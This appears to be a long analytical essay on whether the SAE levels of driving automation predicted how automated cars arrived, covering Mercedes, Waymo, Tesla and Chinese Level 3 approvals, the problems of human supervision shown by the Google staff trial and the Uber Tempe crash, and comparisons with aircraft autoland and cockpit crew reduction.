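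Mercedes at first planned to continue with Level 3. WardsAuto reported that the company was moving engineers to a future Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and to a Level 4 system. By November 2026 the plan had changed. According to IT之家's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进得“太超前”* (2026), chief technology officer Jörg Burzer told the magazine Road & Track that Mercedes would improve its supervised systems and then go directly to Level 4, rather than spend several more years on a slightly better Level 3 system. Mercedes had learned from launching early that being first with a technology doesn't mean customers need it.

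Burzer expected Level 4 cars to enter production after 2030, with a gradual rollout. His predecessor, Markus Schäfer, had been more optimistic, calling privately owned Level 4 cars "absolutely" achievable in The Motor Report's *Level Four self-driving ‘doable’ this decade, says Mercedes-Benz*. Mercedes has now corrected the order of levels in its plan and postponed Level 4, so the new plan could still fail as Ford's did.

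*Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, described Mercedes and BMW as leaving Level 3 only "for now", so both could return to it. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes would mainly have to add backup steering, braking and power to take its current supervised system to Level 3. That supports a modest reading of the levels as a sequence, in which one level gives engineers a base for the next, but it does not show that customers will buy every level.

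### What grew instead

Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which handles more of a journey but at a lower level of automation. The driver enters an address and the car changes lanes, turns at intersections and responds to traffic lights, but the driver must watch throughout. On some motorways, a related feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 85 mph, more than twice Drive Pilot's American limit. Selected Californian owners were to get the software in December 2026 and the rest of the US in spring 2027, according to Bierenkoven in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*.

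Bierenkoven tried Mercedes's Level 2 system for 45 minutes in San Francisco. The car handled a double-parked truck and a scooter rider who cut in front, but the driver had to step in at a construction zone. That is acceptable at Level 2 because the driver is already watching the road. A Level 3 car would have had to detect the problem itself and give the driver time to respond. Mercedes could therefore sell the broader system before solving such cases.

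Supervised systems are also reaching cheaper cars. In December 2026 Walford reported on a Ford hands-free system intended for an electric pickup priced at $28,350, whereas Drive Pilot came only on Mercedes's most expensive saloons. 快科技 reports that the consultancy Capgemini expects the world market for driver assistance to grow from $24 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in the early 2030s. Walford also described an actuarial study projecting that highly automated vehicles would remain a small share of privately owned cars for the next decade.

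Meanwhile, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless taxi rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That was its busiest month in the state, with 50% more rides than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October the company had about 4,000 vehicles, 40 times the number in Honda's entire Level 3 run, and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

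Waymo's California figures look weaker over a longer period. Rides in the third quarter fell 3% from the second, to 4.08 million, though Waymo drove 18% more miles. Cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles. The service also still uses a good deal of human work, even without drivers. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, or about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles.

The operating domain also affected ridership. Waymo returned to freeways at the end of July after more than two months without using them. Hubbard calculated that it averaged about 288,000 rides a week in July and August and roughly 357,000 in September, when freeway access was coming back. A summer lull could explain some of the difference, and Hubbard did not claim that freeways explained all of it.

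On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways because, it said, they kept driving into active construction zones. In one incident, three Waymos entered a closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides in all its markets, the second such interruption of the year in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also issued a software recall covering more than 4,400 vehicles (Walford).

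Waymo was a Level 4 service both before and after the ban, though a passenger going from San Francisco to San Jose would have noticed a large difference.

Other companies fit the same pattern as Waymo. Pony.ai, a Chinese company, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Walford. Motional, which Hyundai backs, began fully driverless rides on Uber's network in Las Vegas on 2 December. Its service covers designated pick-up points in a few districts. Level 4 typically arrives this way, with complete automation in one small area and then in others.

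### Two early objections to the sequence

Templeton argued in 2018 that driver assistance and driverless cars were separate technologies, and that one was not a lower level of the other. He compared them to an escalator and a lift, which both move people between floors. The early history of Google's self-driving car project seems to fit this view. One of the project's leaders first wanted a motorway car that a human would occasionally drive, because it was the easiest to build. Templeton was among those who pushed for a driverless taxi that would work in a limited area.

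He also thought the sequence was popular because a numbered progression suggested that carmakers' expertise in driver assistance would lead them to driverless cars. But when Nevada was writing the first law on driverless cars, the same companies asked it to exempt their driver-assistance projects. Their request treated the two as separate, which is a fair point against them, though a company can want lighter rules for driver assistance and still hope to build on it.

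Social scientists who had spent three years interviewing developers also criticized the numbered scale for making more autonomy look like progress and for giving little attention to where a system works. At the time, developers described both Waymo's minivans in Arizona and the slow pods running on special infrastructure at Heathrow Airport as Level 4. The pods had never been cars with drivers, so they had no Level 2 or Level 3 stage to go through. The researchers wanted developers to state a system's operating conditions instead of its level.

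The two objections lead to different forecasts about whether supervised systems will turn into driverless ones. Templeton's claim that the technologies are separate implies that they should not, while the social scientists' argument allows it if the conditions are narrow enough. Templeton also predicted that cars with a human on standby would be "a footnote of history", which looked like a good forecast for Europe and America by late 2026. Tesla is a test of his claim that the technologies are separate.

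### Tesla and China

Tesla sold supervised driving for years, collected data from customers' cars, and promised that software would eventually remove the need for supervision. In June 2025 it began offering taxi rides in Austin, Texas, in 10 to 12 Model Y cars, each with an employee on board to supervise. After slow progress, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision by August 2026, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

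*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla's total of unsupervised miles then rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September. In the week ending 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor aboard. Musk compared this with Waymo's 406,000 miles a week in the city and declared that there had never been a real contest.

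Musk's comparison was poor because it used Tesla's latest week but Waymo's average for April to June, as Lambert (2026) explained in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Across all markets, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, while Waymo's average for those months was 3.9 million, seven times as many.

In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* pointed out that Tesla did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. By a rough calculation, Tesla's total would have been a little over 8 million if it had driven 558,000 unsupervised miles in each of the roughly 13 weeks after 3 September. Either the fleet grew considerably after October or Tesla counted some supervised miles.

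Even so, the achievement counts against the strong version of Templeton's argument. A company that began with driver assistance now runs cars without a driver, including some Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Within that company, Level 4 came after Level 2 and was built partly on it, so reading the levels as a sequence is correct for those two.

The rest of Tesla's record fits the order of the levels less well. Tesla never sold a Level 3 system before launching its driverless cars. Those cars run in a limited set of cities, mostly in Texas and Florida, where states impose fewer restrictions, while people who buy "Full Self-Driving" for their own cars must still supervise it. (How regulators classify that product is a separate dispute.) *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that Tesla may soon sell Cybercabs to the public, but that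 buyers would not be able to use them yet. Tesla moved from a supervised product that works on most roads to a driverless one by limiting the driverless cars to a few cities.

China is a more direct challenge because it is still promoting Level 3. In December 2025, its industry ministry conditionally approved the first two Level 3 models, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand. China's new mandatory safety standard covers both Level 3 and Level 4, so manufacturers can build to national rules instead of facing the state-by-state approvals that Mercedes complained about in America.

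If Chinese drivers adopt Level 3 in large numbers, the failure of Drive Pilot will look more like a result of price and American regulation than a flaw in Level 3 itself. The UN rules of June 2026 could help Level 3 elsewhere for the same reason. But the first Chinese permits are weak evidence so far, because they limited the Changan car to 50 km/h and the Arcfox to 80 km/h, on designated roads in one city each. Those conditions resemble the ones that made Drive Pilot unattractive.

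China's Level 3 approvals came more than three years after Baidu, a Chinese technology company, won permission in August 2022 to charge for fully driverless taxi rides in Wuhan and Chongqing. The approvals are good evidence that Level 3 may have a future, but they give little reason to think that companies must pass through it to reach Level 4.

### Were the levels to blame?

Driving was harder to automate than almost everyone expected, and that alone can explain the missed dates. BMW and Honda expected to go through Level 3 first, while Ford and General Motors went straight for driverless taxis. If following the order of the levels had caused the delays, Ford and General Motors should have done better. They did worse than Honda on the date of their first product, although they had also set themselves a harder task.

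The levels only partly explain the wrong forecasts about how widely automated cars would operate. They encourage vague forecasts because they leave out the domain, meaning where and under what conditions a car can drive itself. But Musk gave a number and General Motors described dense cities, and both were still wrong. A better classification would have made some forecasts easier to check but no more accurate.

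The levels are more to blame for wrong forecasts about the order in which automated cars would arrive. Forecasters who expected private cars to reach Level 3, then Level 4, and then spread to everyone missed the possibility that a taxi confined to one city could come sooner. Nothing in the numbering suggested this possibility, since Levels 3 and 4 appear as consecutive steps even when they describe products for different customers. BMW's group made this error publicly, and ERTRAC included it in a research roadmap.

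It is much less certain that the level numbers caused the belief. Carmakers already sold cars to private drivers and employed engineers who worked on driver assistance, and they would probably have tried to relieve drivers in traffic jams even if nobody had written J3016. Level 3 was their obvious next product. The levels did not determine that plan, but they gave it a respectable name and a place in a progression.

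Companies that knew the same six levels took different routes to automated cars, and their original businesses predict those routes better than the levels do. Waymo had no cars to sell and went straight to taxis. Mercedes, BMW and Honda extended the driver assistance they were already selling. Ford and General Motors, the carmakers that tried to jump to Level 4, did so largely through separate companies, Argo AI and Cruise. Tesla is a partial exception because it used its customers' cars to develop a taxi service, but it too began by improving the cars it sold.

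## The human role that the middle levels assume

Waymo went straight to taxis partly because it had no cars to sell, and partly because of how its employees had behaved in earlier cars. When it was still a project inside Google, it had lent them cars that drove themselves on the motorway, and its cameras had filmed them doing other things when they were supposed to be supervising.

Both middle levels depend on a person, who supervises at Level 2 and stands by to take over at Level 3. If people can't do those jobs, a carmaker's Level 2 or Level 3 system may work and still be a poor step toward Level 4.

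### Google's staff trial

The trial began in autumn 2012 with modified Lexus SUVs, according to Strauss in *Google Reveals Why It Made Its Cars Completely Driverless*. Employees drove to the freeway, switched the system on, and had to be ready to take the wheel back at any moment. Chris Urmson, who then ran the project, said 140 employees took part, Fortune (2016) reported. One of them, a Porsche owner, at first called the project "stupid" but later did not want to return the car.

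Google had told its staff to stay alert. It had also warned them that cameras would film them and that anyone who broke the rules would lose the car, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*. The cameras recorded people texting, putting on make-up and using a laptop. One employee fell asleep in a car going about 55 mph, Business Insider reported, and Google ended the trial after a few weeks.

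Google had planned to sell a motorway system that would sound an alert when the driver needed to take over. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that videos of the tests had convinced the company this was unsafe, because people "have lost contextual awareness" by the time the alert sounds. (Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* reports his remarks and dates the filmed tests to 2013.) Google therefore gave up on both Level 2 supervision and the Level 3 handover.

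Google never said how many of the 140 misbehaved, and by 2017 Waymo had a commercial interest in the story, since its rivals were selling supervised systems. Still, Google's decision meant giving up what Krafcik described as a quick way to get on the market. The employees knew they were testing a prototype on camera, so ordinary buyers might well have been less careful.

### Bainbridge's argument

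Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the same problem in industrial plants almost 30 years before the trial. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote that engineers see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they know how to. The operator gets the remainder, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

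Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. When changing a plant's output, experienced operators make few adjustments and reach the new level smoothly, while inexperienced operators overcorrect and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

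Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over immediately can't do that and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can keep effective attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, no person can check those decisions as they happen.

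Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

Some of this applies to cars better than the rest. Most people who use Level 2 on the motorway still drive by hand elsewhere, so their skills should fade more slowly than a plant operator's. A busy road also holds attention better than a steady dial. But a plant operator may have several minutes to diagnose a fault, while a driver may have a few seconds. A carmaker also cannot make its customers practise. *The ironies of automation*, a reassessment 30 years on, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

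### What the experiments found

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested the general pattern by combining 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation but were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. Level 2 is well past that point. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about complex systems in real use apply here too.

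Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. The effect of earlier takeovers suggests that laboratory times may be shorter than those in real driving, where a driver might go for months without a takeover.

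In 2017 researchers at Stanford University asked drivers to play a game on a smartphone and then abruptly return to driving. Most of them needed more than five seconds to regain control, according to Arkansas Online's *Robot cars can't count on people* (2017).

The table shows how far a car travels in that time. The first two speeds are the limits of BMW's Level 3 system and of Mercedes's Drive Pilot in Germany, and the third is an ordinary motorway speed. The last column assumes hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared.

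| Speed | Distance in 5 seconds | Distance in 10 seconds | Further distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 83 m | 167 m | 20 m |
| 95 km/h | 132 m | 264 m | 50 m |
| 120 km/h | 167 m | 333 m | 79 m |

A driver who takes five seconds to react and then brakes needs about 100 metres to stop at 60 km/h and about 250 metres at 120 km/h. With a ten-second handover, the distance at 120 km/h is more than 400 metres. A Level 3 car keeps driving during the handover, but it has to detect the need for one that far ahead. If a Level 2 car fails to detect an obstacle while its driver is looking at a phone, neither responds to it.

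Drivers also seem to supervise automation less attentively as they get used to it. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers, ten of whom had a Volvo that could keep itself centred in its lane. After a month, the drivers using that feature were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone. Ten drivers is a small sample, but the change is in the direction that Bainbridge's argument predicts.

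In a more recent review, *From Assistance to Autonomy*, Das and Mostafa (2026) drew on 101 documents and concluded that risks from human factors peak at Levels 2 and 3, because supervisors tire and take over late. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the review did not compare crash rates across the levels. In addition, most research on human factors concerns Levels 2 and 3, as Das and Mostafa acknowledge, so researchers are likely to find the most problems there.

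### The Tempe crash

Uber's experience suggests that paying and training people to supervise is not enough. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own experimental driving system, and an Uber employee was at the wheel to watch the road and intervene.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the collision.

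| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, and its design leaves the response to the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator's account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

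The operator had completed three weeks of training and had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times. She had received a performance reward a few months earlier, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Bainbridge remarked that operators will not monitor a machine effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. That explains her behaviour better than Mackworth's half-hour limit, which doesn't explain it because the show was already playing when the car set off. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency".

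The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's management. Uber had originally put two people in each car and later removed one. It had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the video. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

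The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The job was therefore possible on that road that night, but Uber could not count on an operator still doing it on the 74th run.

The person inside Uber's car had the same job as a Level 2 driver, but the car's SAE level would not have indicated this. The car counts as a Level 4 prototype because Uber designed the system to do all the driving on a set route.

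### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

Improving a supervised system leaves the driver fewer mistakes to catch, but also less reason to pay attention. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its wary driver misses one mistake in 1,000. The car will crash once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make the system 100 times more reliable, so it makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. The driver relaxes and now misses one in five. The car will crash once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

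The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the argument's assumption that inattention grows faster than mistakes decline. That can't continue forever, because inattention reaches its limit once a driver misses every mistake. If the system made one dangerous mistake every million miles, even a driver who was always asleep would crash only once every million miles. The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough that drivers stop paying attention but still needs them to catch its mistakes. A company that gradually improves a supervised system until it needs no driver has to pass through that stage with its customers at the wheel.

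Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in automated vehicle safety, made this argument in a 2022 blog post, with a graph he described as conceptual. He added that supervising a car is a different task from driving one, because the driver has to watch the road and also guess what the car is about to do. If a fire engine is parked ahead, the driver doesn't know whether the car has detected it, and waiting to find out uses up the time needed to brake. At a left turn, the car may pull out in front of oncoming traffic before the driver can stop it.

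In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman proposed that regulators treat advanced Level 2 systems like Level 3. He would classify a car as "Level 2+" if it can change roads by turning at intersections or taking exit ramps, and keep Level 2 for cars that follow a single road. He thinks that nobody can watch an almost perfect system closely for hours, so he would require the car to manage the driver's attention and keep everyone safe until the driver is ready to take over, which might take 10 or 30 seconds, or sometimes longer. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" was his main example, and Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro would also qualify, since it turns at intersections.

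Koopman's test is easy to apply, but it measures what the car can do, not how inattentive its driver becomes. His own examples of complacency include plain Level 2 cars that drove under lorries crossing their path. His proposal might also, in practice, take these systems off the market, because Mercedes could offer a ten-second handover only on mapped motorways in slow traffic, and offering one on city streets would be much harder.

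It is unclear whether that would save lives. Koopman sees no credible evidence that Level 2 makes driving safer, but he points out that the public crash data do not include miles driven, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a reliable crash rate. Without the mileage, it is also hard to show that the more advanced systems are worse.

### Cameras, warnings and slow traffic

Carmakers have three main ways to address inattention: monitoring the driver, giving a longer warning, and limiting where the system works.

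Many Level 2 cars check whether the driver's hands are on the steering wheel. Koopman considers cameras much more effective, especially if they track the driver's gaze and use infrared light at night. The Google and Uber cases show that a camera that only records does little. Both companies filmed their drivers, and Google's drivers knew they were being filmed, but a recording could not alert a driver who had stopped paying attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber began to monitor its operators' attention in real time and put a second person back in the car. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but that is not evidence that they solved it.

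A camera that reacts immediately can detect a driver who is texting or asleep. It may not be able to detect one who is looking at the road but thinking about something else, much like Bainbridge's operators, who could fill in their logs without paying attention. Koopman doubts that monitoring can ensure that drivers react quickly after hours of monotony.

Longer warnings help only if the system detects in time that it needs help. Koopman calls this part of the hardest problem in automated driving, because machine learning performs badly on things that were not in its training data. Uber's system tracked the pedestrian for 4.4 seconds before it determined that a crash was imminent. A warning at that point would have left 1.2 seconds, but most of the drivers in the Stanford study needed more than five. Warning the operator at the first detection would have given her 5.6 seconds, but people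 would soon learn to ignore a system that sounds an alarm for every object it can't classify.

Limiting the domain has the strongest rationale. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap, and a car in a traffic jam can just stop. The UN rules for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, started with low-speed traffic for much the same reason. Koopman thought this a reasonable first step, but noted that there may be a crash at the front of the jam, with debris and dazed people on the road. The drawback of this approach is commercial, as the short sales history of Level 3 showed.

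### The people behind Level 4

Level 4 cars do not need anyone ready to take the wheel, but the companies that run them still employ people to help. These workers usually provide remote assistance, which, unlike remote driving, leaves the car in control.

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. According to Waymo's reply, when a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstruction in its lane, it sends a request to a pool of agents, none of whom watches a particular car. An available agent with the right certification looks at the scene and, for example, suggests a path around the obstruction. The car decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the agent goes back to the pool. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the car often resolves the problem before the agent answers.

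Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week. Roughly half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40 hours a week, or one for every ten cars. A conventional taxi on the road day and night would need about four drivers.

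Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026). Remote assistants are only part of the workforce. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, describes research suggesting that robotaxis redistribute work among different jobs, and Waymo lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security staff.

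Tesla goes further than the others by letting its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, though Tesla described this in its reply as a last resort for moving a stuck car. Under the SAE committee's distinction, a taxi that depended on remote driving to complete its trips would be Level 3. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 the company had never used it outside training.

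None of the seven companies would say how often its staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, but the total number of interactions is unknown. If Waymo's staff helped stopped cars as often everywhere as they did in California in the third quarter, 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, four million miles a week would produce about 19,600 cases. Shared among 70 agents, that is fewer than two an hour each. Requests from moving cars would add to this.

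Markey's office questioned whether cars that need such help are truly autonomous, and whether slow connections make the help dangerous. It cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving unsafe. That finding has little bearing on remote assistance, as the office partly conceded, because a car that brakes and steers for itself does not need an answer within a fraction of a second. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, said its truck should still be able to pull over safely if nobody responds.

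Bad advice is a more serious concern. All seven companies said their cars would reject unsafe suggestions, but Markey's office pointed to an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Remote assistants face a severe form of one of Bainbridge's problems, because they join a situation without knowing what led up to it and have only seconds to understand it.

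They avoid her other problems, though. They respond to requests instead of waiting for a rare failure, so they get regular practice and do not have to keep watching a car that is driving well. Their employers can also select, train and rest them. Waymo retrains its agents every six months. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work and keeps their phones out of reach. A carmaker that sells a Level 2 or Level 3 car has no such control over the person in the driver's seat.

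## Aircraft automation, approved function by function

Airlines, like robotaxi companies, select, train and test the people who supervise their machines, and they have done so for much longer. Engineers automated aircraft one function at a time, regulators approved each function for particular conditions, and pilots did everything else. People who think automation should advance gradually often cite aviation as proof that the approach works. Aviation did advance gradually, but it did not follow a scale from human to machine control.

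### From stabiliser to flight computer

In June 1914 Lawrence Sperry flew past judges near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic climbed out onto a wing. A gyroscopic stabiliser kept the aircraft level by detecting any tilt and moving the control surfaces to correct it, but Sperry still had to navigate, take off and land.

Later autopilots could also hold a compass heading and an altitude by measuring the difference between the desired and actual values and adjusting the controls to correct it. By the early 1980s, airliners such as the Boeing 767 had flight management computers. Pilots entered a route, and the computer calculated an efficient path and speed and directed the autopilot to follow them.

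Pilots can use many of these functions separately. For example, the autothrottle can hold a speed while a pilot steers by hand. The crew may change the division of work many times during a flight, so an airliner has no single level of automation from takeoff to landing.

In September 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including take-off and landing. Almost 80 years later, airline pilots still take off by hand. A forecaster who rated the 1947 flight on a single autonomy scale could have put it at the top level and expected pilotless airliners within a few decades.

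### Landing in fog

Landing is one of the hardest parts of a flight, yet engineers automated it in the 1960s, mainly because of fog. British European Airways had its main base at Heathrow, which fog could close for days at a time. It wanted its new Trident airliners to be able to land in zero visibility. A government research team, the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, had been working on the problem since the 1940s.

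The aircraft follows two radio beams from an instrument landing system (ILS) beside the runway, one marking the centreline and the other the descent path. A radar altimeter measures the aircraft's height and triggers the flare, the slight raising of the nose before touchdown, at about 50 feet. The automatic landing system must work across many combinations of weight, balance, wind and runway slope, so tuning and certifying it takes very many test approaches, according to Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023).

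Even landing became automatic in stages. On early passenger flights, the autopilot controlled only the flare, while the pilots kept the wings level and watched for errors. Engineers then automated the throttle and, as the ground signals improved, let the autopilot steer for longer. In June 1965, a Trident from Paris made the first automatic touchdown with passengers aboard.

Regulators sort landings in poor visibility into categories. Each category has a decision height, at which the pilots must abandon the landing unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights. Each also has a minimum runway visual range, which is how far a pilot on the centreline can see along the runway. The traditional limits, which vary slightly between regulators, are as follows.

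| Category | Decision height | Minimum runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft (60 m) or higher | 550 m |
| II | 100 to 200 ft (30 to 60 m) | 300 m |
| IIIA | Below 100 ft, or none | 175 m |
| IIIB | Below 50 ft (15 m), or none | 50 m |
| IIIC | None | None |

Landing categories classify the conditions for a landing, not how much of it is automated. Most Category III landings are automatic, but in 1989 Alaska Airlines pilots began flying them by hand in dense fog, using a head-up display for guidance. A landing category is therefore closer to an operational domain than to an SAE level.

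An airline can use a category only if the aircraft, the crew and the runway all qualify for it. To qualify, the aircraft needs backup systems. The Trident's autopilot, for example, had three channels, and if the output of one differed from that of the other two, they disconnected it. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can complete the landing after a fault, and fail-passive if it leaves the aircraft stable for the pilot to take over. The distinction resembles the one between SAE Levels 4 and 3, except that aviation regulators tie it to visibility, requiring the aircraft to depend less on the pilots when they can see less.

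The runway's radio beams must be accurate because there is little time to correct an error. On a standard approach, an aircraft at 300 feet is about 6,000 feet from touchdown, and at 100 feet it is about 2,000 feet away. A small course correction takes about ten seconds, or 3,000 feet at 180 knots, so the aircraft must be well aligned by the time it reaches 100 feet. Other aircraft near the runway can distort the beams, so controllers must space landings further apart, which reduces the airport's capacity.

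The crew also needs special training. The same aircraft might therefore land in thick fog at Heathrow but have to divert from a smaller airport in equally thick fog.

### How little airlines use automatic landing

Airliners have been able to land automatically for about 60 years, but they rarely do. According to the European Commission, "some estimates" put automatic landings at about 1% of commercial flights. In the online forum thread *'Autoland' function question for pilots*, an airline pilot guessed that the share was probably below 1%, and that crews used autoland only in poor visibility or for practice. Neither figure is a proper count, and the share must be higher at foggy airports.

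In clear weather, an automatic landing brings the airline little benefit. It requires special equipment at the airport and often has a stricter wind limit than a manual landing. Landing by hand also keeps the pilots in practice. Automatic landing worked by 1970, but a forecast that airlines would soon use it for most flights would have been too high by a factor of about 100.

Taxiing and take-off are still largely manual. According to Fly Away Simulation, a website for flight-simulator users, a pilot controls the take-off, sometimes with the autothrottle setting the power, and the autopilot usually handles the climb, cruise and early descent. Automating the take-off would gain airlines little, because pilots can already take off in quite thick fog if they can see enough of the centreline to keep straight. An aircraft on the ground can also wait for fog to clear, while one in the air is burning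 fuel.

Taxiing is more like driving a car, since the pilot steers around other vehicles and follows signs and spoken instructions. The need to taxi also limits how useful automatic landing can be. Airlines have never used Category IIIC, which allows landing with no visibility, in regular service, partly because the crew could not then find its way to the gate.

The technology for automating the rest exists, at least in tests. *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*, an article in the flying magazine FLYER, describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots kept their hands just over the controls.

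### Why airliners still have two pilots

In the early 1950s, a long-haul airliner might have had five people in the cockpit. Three of those posts have gone.

| Post | Work | What replaced it | When the post largely disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending and receiving Morse code | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves | 1950s and 1960s |
| Navigator | Working out the position from stars and radio signals | Doppler radar and inertial navigation | 1960s and 1970s |
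| Flight engineer | Managing engines, fuel and electrical systems | Computers that monitor those systems and display faults | 1980s onwards |

Each reduction in crew size required people's agreement as well as new technology. American pilots' unions opposed removing the flight engineer until a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new generation of airliners safely. Ansett, an Australian airline, still flew its Boeing 767s with a flight engineer for years under an agreement with its unions, while other airlines flew the same model with two pilots. Crew size was therefore a poor guide to how automated an aircraft was.

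A light propeller plane with almost no automation may have one pilot, while a highly automated airliner has two. European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet or in an aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

Cockpit crews shrank from five to two because equipment could take over the specialist jobs of the radio operator, navigator and flight engineer. The second pilot's job deliberately overlaps with the first's, so that each pilot can check the other's work and take over if the other falls ill. Removing the second pilot is a different problem because it means replacing a safeguard against human error. The drop from five to two is therefore a poor guide to whether crews will shrink to one.

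### Two crews that misunderstood their automation

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

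French investigators found in 2012 that the crew had not connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it and had never recognised the stall, although the stall warning had once sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat as valid, and it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The investigators also pointed to the pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument about fading skills.

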